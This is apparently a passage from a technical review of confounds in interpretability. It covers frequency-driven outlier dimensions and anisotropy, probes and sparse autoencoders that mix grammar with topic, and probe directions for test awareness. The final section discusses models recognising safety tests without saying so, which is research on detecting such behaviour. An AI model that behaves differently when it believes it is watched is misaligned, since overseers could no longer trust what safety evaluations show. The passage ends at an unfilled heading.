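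| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 |

Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

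The outliers favored common words in the first five models in the table, but the other three did not show this pattern clearly. When Macocco and colleagues set everything except Pythia-12B's 36 outliers to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was still right 4.7 percent of the time. Guessing common words is a sensible fallback because "the" and "a" alone were the correct answer in 7.5 percent of the passages.

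The boost to common words hardly depends on the context. Even in passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States", its outlier coordinates added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when it predicted "the". A boost of 5 multiplies a word's odds by about 150 compared with a word that gets no boost. The model's other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh this whenever a rarer word fits better.

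The outliers emerged during training. After 500 steps, Pythia-12B already overpredicted words such as "the" and "and", although it had only one outlier dimension. Many more appeared by steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them reduced accuracy more and more as training continued.

Switching off outliers had the opposite effect in BERT, which then predicted common words more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the studies used different types of model and defined outliers differently. Another difference is that Puccetti and colleagues related the outliers to the frequency of the token BERT was reading, while Macocco and colleagues related them to the frequency of the token the model was about to predict. Either frequency could be a nuisance attribute for a concept direction.

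### Distorted similarity

A frequent word's activations also vary more from one sentence to another, because words such as "the" and "out" occur in more kinds of contexts than rare words do. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, measured this variation in BERT by finding the smallest sphere that contained ten activations of the same word. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.63 with log frequency. This is compatible with the finding of Li and colleagues that rare words are farther apart, because Li and colleagues compared the fixed embeddings of different words.

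The larger clouds distort cosine similarity. Zhou and colleagues converted cosines to a ten-point scale and compared them with human ratings of how similar two words were. The cosine for "alcohol" and "chemistry", which had some of the smallest clouds, corresponded to a rating of 5.8, but people gave the pair 3.6. The cosine for "eliminate" and "out", which had some of the largest, corresponded to 0.76, but people gave 4.4. The error correlated more strongly with cloud size (up to 0.42) than with frequency (0.10 to 0.20). Frequency is probably only part of the cause, since common words also tend to have more meanings.

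Names of countries showed the same effect. The clouds for African countries had an average radius 15 percent smaller than those for North American countries, and BERT represented African countries as more similar to one another than it did North American and European countries. Part of this may come from how often the names appear in books and on Wikipedia, but a researcher could mistake it for a belief about Africa that the model had learned.

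### A frequency component in a concept direction

The same bias can enter a difference of means. Suppose that a word's vector is

x = Tu + 0.5Lf + other features

where T is 1 for positive words and 0 for negative ones, and L is the base-10 logarithm of the word's occurrences per million. The unit vectors u and f are orthogonal. The table gives L for two pairs of word lists, with rough values rounded to whole numbers.

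| List | Words, with L in parentheses | Average L |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched, positive | good (3), great (3), happy (2), nice (2) | 2.5 |
| Unmatched, negative | awful (1), grim (1), dismal (0), woeful (0) | 0.5 |
| Matched, positive | happy (2), nice (2), cheerful (1), blissful (0) | 1.25 |
| Matched, negative | bad (2), sad (2), awful (1), dismal (0) | 1.25 |

If the other features average out, the difference of means for the unmatched lists is u + 0.5 × (2.5 − 0.5)f = u + f, so frequency has as much weight as sentiment. Of two neutral nouns, "table" (L = 2) scores 1.5 higher than "trivet" (L = −1), which is 75 percent of the gap of 2 between the lists. Every positive word on the lists still scores above every negative one, so the AUROC is 1.

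Both matched lists have the same average L, so the difference of means is u. "Table" and "trivet" now get the same score.

Each word in one matched list has the same frequency as its counterpart in the other. In this example, equal average log frequencies would be enough because the effect is linear in log frequency. If the effect were curved, two lists with the same average could still give the direction a frequency component. Matching also can't remove the effect of any overlap between u and f.

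A component that is identical in all vectors doesn't affect a difference of means, because it cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The nearly constant boost from Pythia's outliers would therefore mostly disappear, leaving only the part that differs between the two groups.

### The gender direction

The best-documented example of a frequency component is in the gender direction of static word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. Researchers computed this direction from differences such as "he" minus "she" and used it to measure or remove stereotypes. In *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), Wang, Lin and colleagues changed how often one word of a gender pair occurred in the training text. This rotated the pair's difference vector relative to those of other gender pairs, even though the word's meaning stayed the same. Removing a frequency-related component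 before computing the gender direction made it easier to remove gender bias from the embeddings.

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Rosati and colleagues found that two standard kinds of embeddings tended to make frequent words look male. The effect persisted when they randomly shuffled the words of the training text, which destroyed all associations between words but left their frequencies unchanged. It therefore had to come from frequency rather than stereotypes in the text. One likely reason is that "he" is more common than "she" in most English text, which would give the difference between their embeddings a frequency component.

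This kind of evidence is scarce for directions in current language models. The closest comes from Klein's placebo edits, which swapped neutral words for synonyms and moved the scores only slightly. Synonyms often differ in frequency, so a strong frequency effect might have shown up. But the edits did not make words consistently rarer or more common, and Klein averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, which would dilute the effect of changing a few words.

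A direction taken from the last token's activation, close to the model's output, is probably more likely to pick up word frequency. Macocco and colleagues found that some outlier dimensions vary with the frequency of the predicted token. If the positive examples in a dataset tend to stop just before a common word and the negative ones before a rare word, their difference of means could include this variation. Matching the frequencies of the words in the texts wouldn't remove it, because the predicted word comes after the text.

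### Is frequency the cause of anisotropy?

Word frequency can explain a shared direction, but some models that don't predict words are also anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that the attention mechanism itself causes anisotropy.

Models that read characters or bytes have no long list of rare words. Among these models, the ones that also predicted characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the ones that predicted words or parts of words. Three families of speech models had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image models built on attention were anisotropic in at least some layers, while most built on convolutions, an older method that combines nearby pixels, were not.

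Godey and colleagues then looked for a mechanism. When they added the same vector to every input of an untrained BERT layer, attention became more selective, meaning each token drew most of its information from fewer others. Longer vectors had a stronger effect. In a BERT model they followed through training, the vectors that attention compares also drifted along a common line as attention became more selective. They suggest that training favors selective attention and that a shared drift is one way to achieve it.

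This makes anisotropy likely in a transformer, but calling it "inherent" is too strong. Two of the image transformers in the study, ViT and MiT, had low average cosines. Ethayarajh also found anisotropy in every layer of ELMo above the input, even though ELMo has no self-attention. The byte models don't rule out frequency as a cause, because spaces and the letter "e" are common in English text while many byte values almost never occur.

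*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) identifies another exception, the larger Pythia models. They are ordinary transformers trained on ordinary text, but their vectors are nearly isotropic. Machina and Mercer attribute this to how these models learned to set their final normalization step. If so, self-attention and skewed word frequencies aren't enough to make a model anisotropic, and details of its design and training also matter. A nearly isotropic model can still have coordinates dedicated to frequency, since Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, has 36 outlier dimensions that favor common words.

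A model can also be anisotropic without having outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that Godey and colleagues found to be anisotropic. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the reason may be its small vocabulary, which has a few dozen units instead of tens of thousands. Frequency may therefore explain outlier dimensions better than it explains anisotropy in general.

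In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose that the structure of language contributes. In their account, the vectors for related words lie near a curved surface, and syntax favors a few directions along it. Training then strengthens the directions that run along the surface more than those that point away from it. To test this, they estimated the directions along the surface from activations at several points in training and compared them with the model's training updates. The updates were unusually large along these directions, and more uneven than along the same number of perpendicular ones.

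In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the input embeddings of common tokens moved less during training than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between a token's log frequency and its embedding's average distance from its central position. The correlations were weaker in the two EuroBERT models, at about −0.2 and 0.1.

These results support the idea that training reinforces directions that are already prominent, but they don't show that syntax made them prominent. Common tokens could move less because they receive more updates and settle sooner.

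Both explanations could be true, and each may matter most in different layers. The pushes on rare tokens act on the unembedding vectors, so they should affect the last layers most, while attention operates throughout the model. Together, they could explain why GPT-2's average cosine similarity is 0.6 in the middle layers and nearly 1 at the end.

Controlled training runs could separate the causes of anisotropy. If word frequency is the main cause, anisotropy should fall when a transformer trains on artificial text with normal grammar but equally common words. If syntax is the main cause, anisotropy should fall when the transformer trains on ordinary text with its words shuffled, which preserves their frequencies. Researchers could test the role of self-attention by replacing it with another mechanism and training on the same text. Comparing normalization steps would show how much design choices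 matter.

One experiment of this kind changed only what the model learned from each token. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) describes small models in which each token shared part of its training signal with tokens that serve as the same parts of speech, so a rare verb would benefit from the updates for common verbs.

The study measured frequency bias with pairs of sentences such as "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". The bias was the difference between a model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence had the more common words and its accuracy when that sentence had the rarer ones. In standard models, this difference was as high as 13.7 percentage points. The new method reduced both this bias and anisotropy, so the two seem to be connected. But the method both gave rare tokens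 more training signal and taught the model about grammar, so we can't tell which change mattered.

### What centering and removing components can fix

The simplest correction is to center the vectors by subtracting their average from each one. This removes the shared component that inflates cosines, as in the example with (3, 1) and (3, −1). Shravan centers embeddings before comparing them because related and unrelated words can otherwise both have high cosines.

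Centering does not change a difference of means, because subtracting the same vector from every example shifts both class averages equally. It also shifts all projection scores by the same amount, which leaves their AUROC unchanged. In the word-list example, the direction would still be u + f after centering.

Centered cosines don't necessarily reflect meaning either. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbors of "run" after centering were all the same word with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation, and did not include "running" or "runner".

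A stronger correction also removes the top principal components. Shravan describes 2018 work by Mu and Viswanath, who found that the mean and a few top components of static word embeddings mainly encoded frequency. Subtracting both improved performance on tasks that used the embeddings. In the word-list example, if f were one of these components, removing it would turn u + f into u.

The correction assumes that the top components contain nothing else of interest. If a concept direction has a cosine of 0.6 with a removed component, it loses 36 percent of its squared length. A concept that separates two very distinct modes of behavior could be the largest source of variation in the dataset. Its direction may then be the first component, and removing that component would delete the concept. Before removing a component, a researcher can check whether scores along it correlate with log frequency,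 the target concept, or both.

Li and colleagues trained a second network to transform BERT's sentence vectors into an evenly spread cloud. The transformation could be exactly reversed, so no information was deleted. The correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings rose from 0.59 to 0.71 on one benchmark but fell slightly, from 0.638 to 0.631, on another.

According to the review in the syntactic smoothing study, reducing anisotropy has helped with comparing sentences but hasn't consistently improved performance on general language tasks. The review also cites work suggesting that higher anisotropy can help with grouping texts by meaning.

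Removing a component from saved activations changes only the researcher's measurement, but removing it while the model runs can take away something the model needs. In the five models whose outliers favor common words, setting those outliers to zero lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points. A model may be able to adapt, however. Puccetti and colleagues mention earlier work in which BERT recovered fully when researchers removed its outliers before fine-tuning instead of afterward.

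For a direction built from word lists, matching the lists on frequency is usually safer. It removes the frequency difference between them and leaves everything else in the activations intact, including any part of the concept that lies in the top components.

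## Can probes or sparse autoencoders separate grammar from topic?

Balancing grammar and topic is harder than matching two lists of words on frequency, because grammar and topic vary together across whole texts. Encyclopedias use more past tense and passive voice, question sites contain more questions, and novels contain more dialogue. Probes can separate grammar from topic fairly well if they are trained on examples where the two vary independently. Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, and whether they separate the two depends on their design and training text.

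### Why a "passive voice" direction can track topic

According to Biber (2012), decades of research on large text collections have shown that vocabulary and grammar are closely connected, and that averages over all of English hide patterns specific to conversation or academic writing. For example, roughly a quarter of the finite verbs in academic prose are passive, while informal conversation has very few passives. *The Passive across Two Registers of Present-Day British English* (2023) compares these two kinds of text and finds that their different purposes decisively affect how often people use the passive. *How passive voice gets affected by popularization* (2023) notes that genres with many passives also tend to be abstract and technical.

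Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 sentences as active or passive and gets these invented counts:

| Source | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Research articles | 250 | 750 |
| Novels | 50 | 950 |

Research articles supply 83 percent of the passive sentences and 44 percent of the active ones. The difference, 0.39, takes the place of 2ρ − 1 in the earlier formula for the difference of means. In BERT, activations from different corpora occupied separate regions, so topic may well move activations further than voice does. If topic moves them three times as far, in an orthogonal direction, the nuisance sensitivity is 3² × 0.39, or 3.5, which means that moving a sentence from a novel to a research article changes its "passive" score 3.5 times as much as making it passive does.

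Without noise, this direction still has an AUROC of 0.93 on such text, compared with 0.75 on test data with equal numbers in all four cells of the table.

Balancing the sources would not be enough, because voice also depends on the verb. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) counts active and passive uses of several verbs in a training corpus. "Carry" was passive in 2,181 of 9,841 uses (22 percent), "resemble" in 1 of 1,374, and "last" in 4 of 727. Even those four seem to be errors by the labeling software, which misread phrases such as "It's lasted 75 years". A probe can therefore label a sentence with "last" as active from the verb alone.

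### The nonsense-word test

Around 2020, researchers often cited successful probes as evidence that BERT had learned grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether those probes relied partly on word meanings. They took sentences with known grammatical structure and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical form. "The dog chases a ball" might become "The prov smongs a clant". They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

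The probes predicted a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In the example, "the" links to "dog" and "dog" links to "chases", so "the" is two steps from "chases". The structural probe predicted the number of steps between every pair of words. The perceptron probe was trained to get as many links right as possible. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained both on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested them on the nonsense sentences.

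The perceptron probe's share of correct links fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. With BERT, its share was still 20.4 points higher than that of a probe that used only word positions and context-free word vectors.

The structural probe's score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances. A baseline that ignored the words and guessed the most common tree for each sentence length did nearly as well. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

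These results show that the probes relied partly on meaning. They don't show that the models lacked grammatical information, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't claim that they do. The probes were trained only on normal text, so they may have learned to use meaning even if purely grammatical information was also available. The invented words were also rare or absent in the models' training data, so the models may have represented those sentences poorly.

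Some sentences also can't be parsed without knowing what their words mean. In "She eats pasta with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" describes the eating, but in "She eats pasta with a sauce", "with a sauce" describes the pasta. If invented words replace both nouns, no reader can tell which structure is right, yet only the original sentence's parse tree is scored as correct. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore be unavoidable.

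### A dataset with four known concepts

A better test would vary grammar and topic independently in both the training and the test sentences. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built such a dataset with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences by choosing at random among templates and words. Each sentence had four labels:

| Concept | Possible labels |
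|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

The words were chosen by rule to fit the labels, so no one had to label the sentences afterward. For instance, "The event was explained in the recent report" is labeled passive, past, neutral and news. There were 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

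By default, the four concepts were independent. To correlate two of them, the researchers included extra sentences with both, such as positive sentences about science. They raised the correlation coefficient in steps from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two labels always go together. For two balanced labels, a coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to ρ = 0.9 in Klein's experiment. The test sentences always had independent labels.

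Using activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, Mueller and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 11 labels and compared the probes with four kinds of sparse autoencoder that did not use the labels. ReLU autoencoders, which set negative feature values to zero, and top-k autoencoders, which keep only the largest few, are standard designs. SpADE allows for concepts with less regular shapes, and the sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences. They also tested existing autoencoders trained on large collections of natural text.

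For each label, the researchers found the single feature that correlated with it most strongly in the training data, then averaged these features' correlations with their labels on the test data. Probes did best by a wide margin until the training correlation reached about 0.9, where their scores dropped sharply. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders stayed level even at a correlation of 1. Results were similar when the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead, except that the autoencoders trained on natural text were much better at finding past tense than those trained on the generated sentences.

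A second set of scores measured how concepts and features matched up. Disentanglement is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. A feature that helped equally with two of the four concepts would score 0.5. Completeness scores each concept instead, and is 1 if a single feature carries everything about it. The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement because most features responded to only one concept, but low on completeness because each concept was spread over many features. A probe usually needed about ten of these features to do well.

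Mueller and colleagues conclude that if the autoencoder has the right design, a correlation in the data may not matter much unless it is nearly complete. This is more optimistic than Klein's finding that a correlation of 0.8 moved some scores more than halfway to the other class. The results may differ partly because the generated sentences are so simple that probes label them almost perfectly. The earlier formulas show that a trained probe gives little weight to a nuisance when the target is that easy to read.

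The measure can also give a mixture a high score. On test data where the target T and the nuisance N have independent labels, T + 0.5N has a correlation of 0.89 with T, even though changing only N moves it half as far as changing only T. The correlated pairs in the experiment were domain with sentiment and tense with voice, so it didn't test grammar correlated with topic, which is the most common combination in real text.

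### Why steering one feature moved several concepts

If most features respond to only one concept, we might expect steering with a feature to change only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the top feature for each label, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and ran the rest of the model. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every label had changed.

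They defined selectivity as the change in the intended label divided by the sum of the changes in the labels of all other concepts, ignoring signs. A selectivity of 1 means the intended change was as large as all the side effects combined. The table gives averages over features.

| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
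| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Each feature could have side effects on seven to nine labels. A selectivity of 0.25 means a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended change, and 0.84 means it was about 15 percent as large. A few features were much more selective than average.

Correlated training data can't be the main cause, because selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of 0.98 or more), so the features didn't interact either. Each feature must therefore have moved several concepts by itself.

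This can happen because a feature's reading direction may detect only passive sentences while its writing direction, which is used for steering, also has a component along past tense. Later layers can also turn a single change into several. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues' earlier finding that the features that best detected a concept were almost never the ones that best controlled it. When Mueller and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the output, the effects were larger but slightly less selective.

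Some of the side effects may also come from the probes that measured them. The researchers confirmed that each probe predicted the other concepts no better than chance, but a confounded probe can pass this check. For example, if T and N are each 0 or 1, a probe could have a score of T + 0.5N and a cutoff of 0.75. It would label T perfectly and N at chance, but changing N would still change its score. The probes were trained on independent labels, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out if the concepts overlap.

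### How an autoencoder merges features that occur together

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another problem with sparse autoencoders trained on natural text, which it calls feature hedging. If an autoencoder has too few features to give every concept its own, it can reduce its error by mixing concepts that occur together.

Their simplest example has two concepts, "science" and "passive", and an autoencoder with only one feature. Each concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, and the two vectors are orthogonal. In this example, passive sentences occur only in scientific text. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation by projecting it onto the feature's direction, and the error is the squared length of the remainder.

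| Sentence | Share of text | Error, pure "science" direction | Error, best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, active | 30% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Science, passive | 10% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The pure "science" direction fits active sentences exactly but misses the passive part of passive ones. Tilting it 17 degrees toward "passive" adds a small error to the active sentences and removes more than half of the error on the passive ones. The best direction therefore gives "passive" 30 percent as much weight as "science". The highest-scoring sentences are all scientific passives, so a researcher who read only those could easily name the feature after the wrong concept.

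A penalty on the number of active features doesn't prevent the mixing here, because the mixed feature is active in the same sentences as the pure one. If passive sentences also occurred outside science, a strong enough penalty could prevent it. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one gets a negative component of the other, and the penalty again makes no difference. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports the same pattern of signs in a larger simulation, and no mixing when the concepts were uncorrelated.

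More features reduce hedging but can cause a different problem, which researchers call absorption. With two features, the autoencoder in the example might use one for scientific passives and switch off the other, "science", whenever the first is active. Science would then seem to be absent from some scientific sentences. Absorption gets worse as autoencoders get larger. When two concepts were correlated but neither depended on the other, an autoencoder with two features learned both correctly.

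To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained autoencoders and continued training. An old feature that contained part of a concept should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. In Gemma-2-2B, old features shifted along the new directions more than chance would predict. The shifts were largest in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but also occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, the new feature responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet.

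Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal in language models, since even very large autoencoders seem to miss some concepts and nearly all concepts correlate with others. Their measurements support this by showing that features shift when others are added, but they don't show how much information about topic a typical grammatical feature contains.

### How much depends on the training text

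If autoencoders mix concepts that occur together, their features should depend on the text they learn from. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small chat model Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, gives the clearest example. An autoencoder trained on general web text could not use a small number of features to reconstruct the model's direction for refusing requests. One trained on chat data did this much better, and its features were more useful for steering. Both autoencoders used the same language model, so the difference came from the training text.

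Most other evidence is harder to interpret. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M activations from two web corpora, using 100 million tokens of each. Some features matched and others didn't. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and the resulting autoencoders shared just 30 percent of their features. A comparison of two corpora therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs on one of them with different starting weights.

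Common phrases also seem to strongly influence what autoencoders learn. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that autoencoder features are organized around the most common short sequences of tokens in the training text, and that autoencoders reconstruct these sequences most accurately. In an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2, 76 percent of the features could each be activated by a single token. The minority that didn't respond to any common sequence seemed to be more about meaning.

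### The best case for sparse autoencoders

The strongest evidence that autoencoders can separate topic from grammar comes from designs that use word order. A passage about photosynthesis stays on that topic for many words, while the part of speech changes from one word to the next. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used this difference to train autoencoders without labels. They trained 20 percent of the features to have similar values on neighboring tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. The remaining features had to account for whatever was left.

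The researchers tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with exam questions from many subjects. In a two-dimensional map, the steady features grouped tokens by subject and by question, while the others grouped them more by part of speech. An ordinary autoencoder's features grouped them mostly by part of speech. Probes predicted the subject much better from the new features than from those of ordinary autoencoders, and predicted part of speech little or no worse.

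This works because part of speech changes from word to word, while topic changes much more slowly. But voice and tense can also stay the same over long stretches. A novel can stay in the past tense for hundreds of pages, and the methods section of a research article may use the passive in nearly every sentence. A feature for past tense could therefore end up among the steady features, where nothing in the training separates it from topic.

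Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid deciding in advance which features should be steady. Each of their features has a state that carries over from one token to the next:

new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × current activation

The autoencoder learns a separate λ for each feature. After ten tokens, almost nothing of a state remains with λ = 0.5, but about 35 percent remains with λ = 0.9. Most features decayed quickly. A probe that used only the slowest features predicted a text's subject nearly as well as a probe whose features the researchers had chosen using subject labels. This is good evidence that autoencoders can find topic without labels, but the method has the same difficulty with grammatical properties that persist across many tokens.

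*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find grammatical features that work in many unrelated languages. Such a feature can't depend on the vocabulary of any one language, but it could still respond to a style that accompanies the grammar in all of them.

Labels help when they are available. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the target concepts combined a word with its grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. Autoencoders trained with labels for these concepts had features that matched them better than ordinary autoencoders' features did. This is expected, because ordinary autoencoders are trained without information about which concepts a researcher cares about.

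### Predicting the activation from the labels

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse ordinary probing with an "encoding probe", a regression that predicts the activations from several labeled properties at once. To measure what one property explains that the others can't, they leave it out and see how much more of the variance in the activations goes unexplained.

Suppose a coordinate of the activation is 1 for every sentence from a research article and 0 for every sentence from a novel, regardless of voice. An ordinary probe could use it to predict voice with an AUROC of 0.70, because most passives come from articles. An encoding probe given both source and voice would predict the coordinate perfectly. Leaving out voice would not change the prediction, so the measured contribution of voice would be zero. Leaving out source would raise the unexplained variance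 from 0 to 92 percent.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to versions of the speech model wav2vec 2.0, using transcripts and recordings of audiobooks. The grammatical properties they studied included part of speech, a word's role in the sentence and its depth in the parse tree. They represented the words themselves with static word vectors of 100 numbers each. These vectors alone predicted part of speech with 63 percent accuracy, so a probe for part of speech could have relied largely on word identity.

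| Question | Ordinary probe | Encoding probe |
|---|---|---|
| Do BERT's activations contain grammar? | Yes | Yes, beyond what the word vectors explain |
| Do words or grammar contribute more in BERT? | Can't tell | Words |
| In the basic speech model, does the speaker or the speech sound matter more? | 94.5% accuracy for speakers, 70.3% for sounds, but not comparable | Sounds |
| Do the last layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers contain speech sounds? | Yes | They explain almost nothing |

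Both methods indicate that BERT encodes grammar, and the encoding probe rules out the simplest alternative, that the apparent grammar is only word identity. Their results differ more in the speech models because the methods measure different things. If a property shifts one low-variance coordinate by a small but reliable amount, an ordinary probe can detect it perfectly even though it explains almost none of the total variance. A small contribution to the variance therefore doesn't mean that the property is absent or the model ignores it.

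A property's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution in the basic speech model fell to 57 percent of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29 percent. This may partly explain the finding that words contribute more than grammar. The comparison between speakers and sounds is safer, because there were about 250 speaker labels and far fewer types of sound.

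An encoding probe can adjust only for the properties it includes. Static word vectors capture some of a text's topic but ignore context, so some of the variance credited to grammar could come from topic or style. Adding labels for each text's source and subject would show how much, if the texts include enough combinations of grammar and source, such as passive sentences in novels.

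## Do directions for truth, refusal and test awareness survive a change of wording?

A reliable truth direction could show that a model represents its own answer as false. A reliable test-awareness direction could show that a model recognizes a safety test, so its good behavior there might not carry over to ordinary use. But true statements also tend to pair words that often occur together, and tests differ from ordinary requests in format and vocabulary. Changing the wording can show whether a direction tracks the concept or these other features.

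A model's written reasoning is not enough to detect test awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two Anthropic models. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. Researchers therefore look for signs of recognition in the model's activations.

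### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The usual way to find a direction for test awareness is to write some prompts that announce a test and others that describe ordinary use, then take the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. The method doesn't determine how to word the prompts, and the wording varies between papers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts with openings such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes pairs in which an assistant answers yes or no to the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?"

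Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the choice of framing matters. Noël wrote six texts that announce a test, such as a trial monitored by an oversight team, and six that describe ordinary use, such as a private chat. Pairing each test text with each ordinary one gave 36 framing pairs. Every pair surrounded the same task text, so any difference between the resulting directions had to come from the framing.

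In ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, directions computed from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is so high partly because the same task text appears on both sides of each difference and mostly cancels out, so a single task was enough to recover a direction almost exactly. In another researcher's published pairs, whose wording varied from item to item, directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.93.

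Twenty-seven percent of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, 40 percent depended on the text that announced the test, and 32 percent depended on the text that described ordinary use. These shares imply that the average cosine of 0.37 combines quite different cases. The directions from two pairs should have a cosine of about 0.67 (0.27 + 0.40) if the pairs share the test text, about 0.59 if they share the ordinary-use text, and only 0.27 if they share neither.

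A cosine of 0.27 is still far higher than chance would produce in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The common part might represent being tested, or something else that the six test framings share, such as a more formal tone.

### Does test awareness grow with model size?

Researchers have used these directions to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël scored each direction on a standard set of 400 prompts, some multiple-choice questions about testing and the rest real requests from users. The score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.30 both give a score of 0.20.

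The next table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for one test framing, the monitored trial, combined with three descriptions of ordinary use. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service that answers an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
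| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across 36 framing pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both their correlations fall within this range. A researcher who tries only one wording could find either trend.

Four models are very few for a correlation, and the −0.82 for private chat comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. But when Noël repeatedly split the 400 test prompts in half, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, so the trends were not just noise from the choice of prompts. The correlations also had both signs in two other model families, ranging from −0.62 to nearly +1 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to nearly +1 in OLMo-2. In OLMo-2, however, 83 percent of the framing pairs gave a positive trend,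 so most researchers would have found the same sign.

### How little of the score belongs to the model

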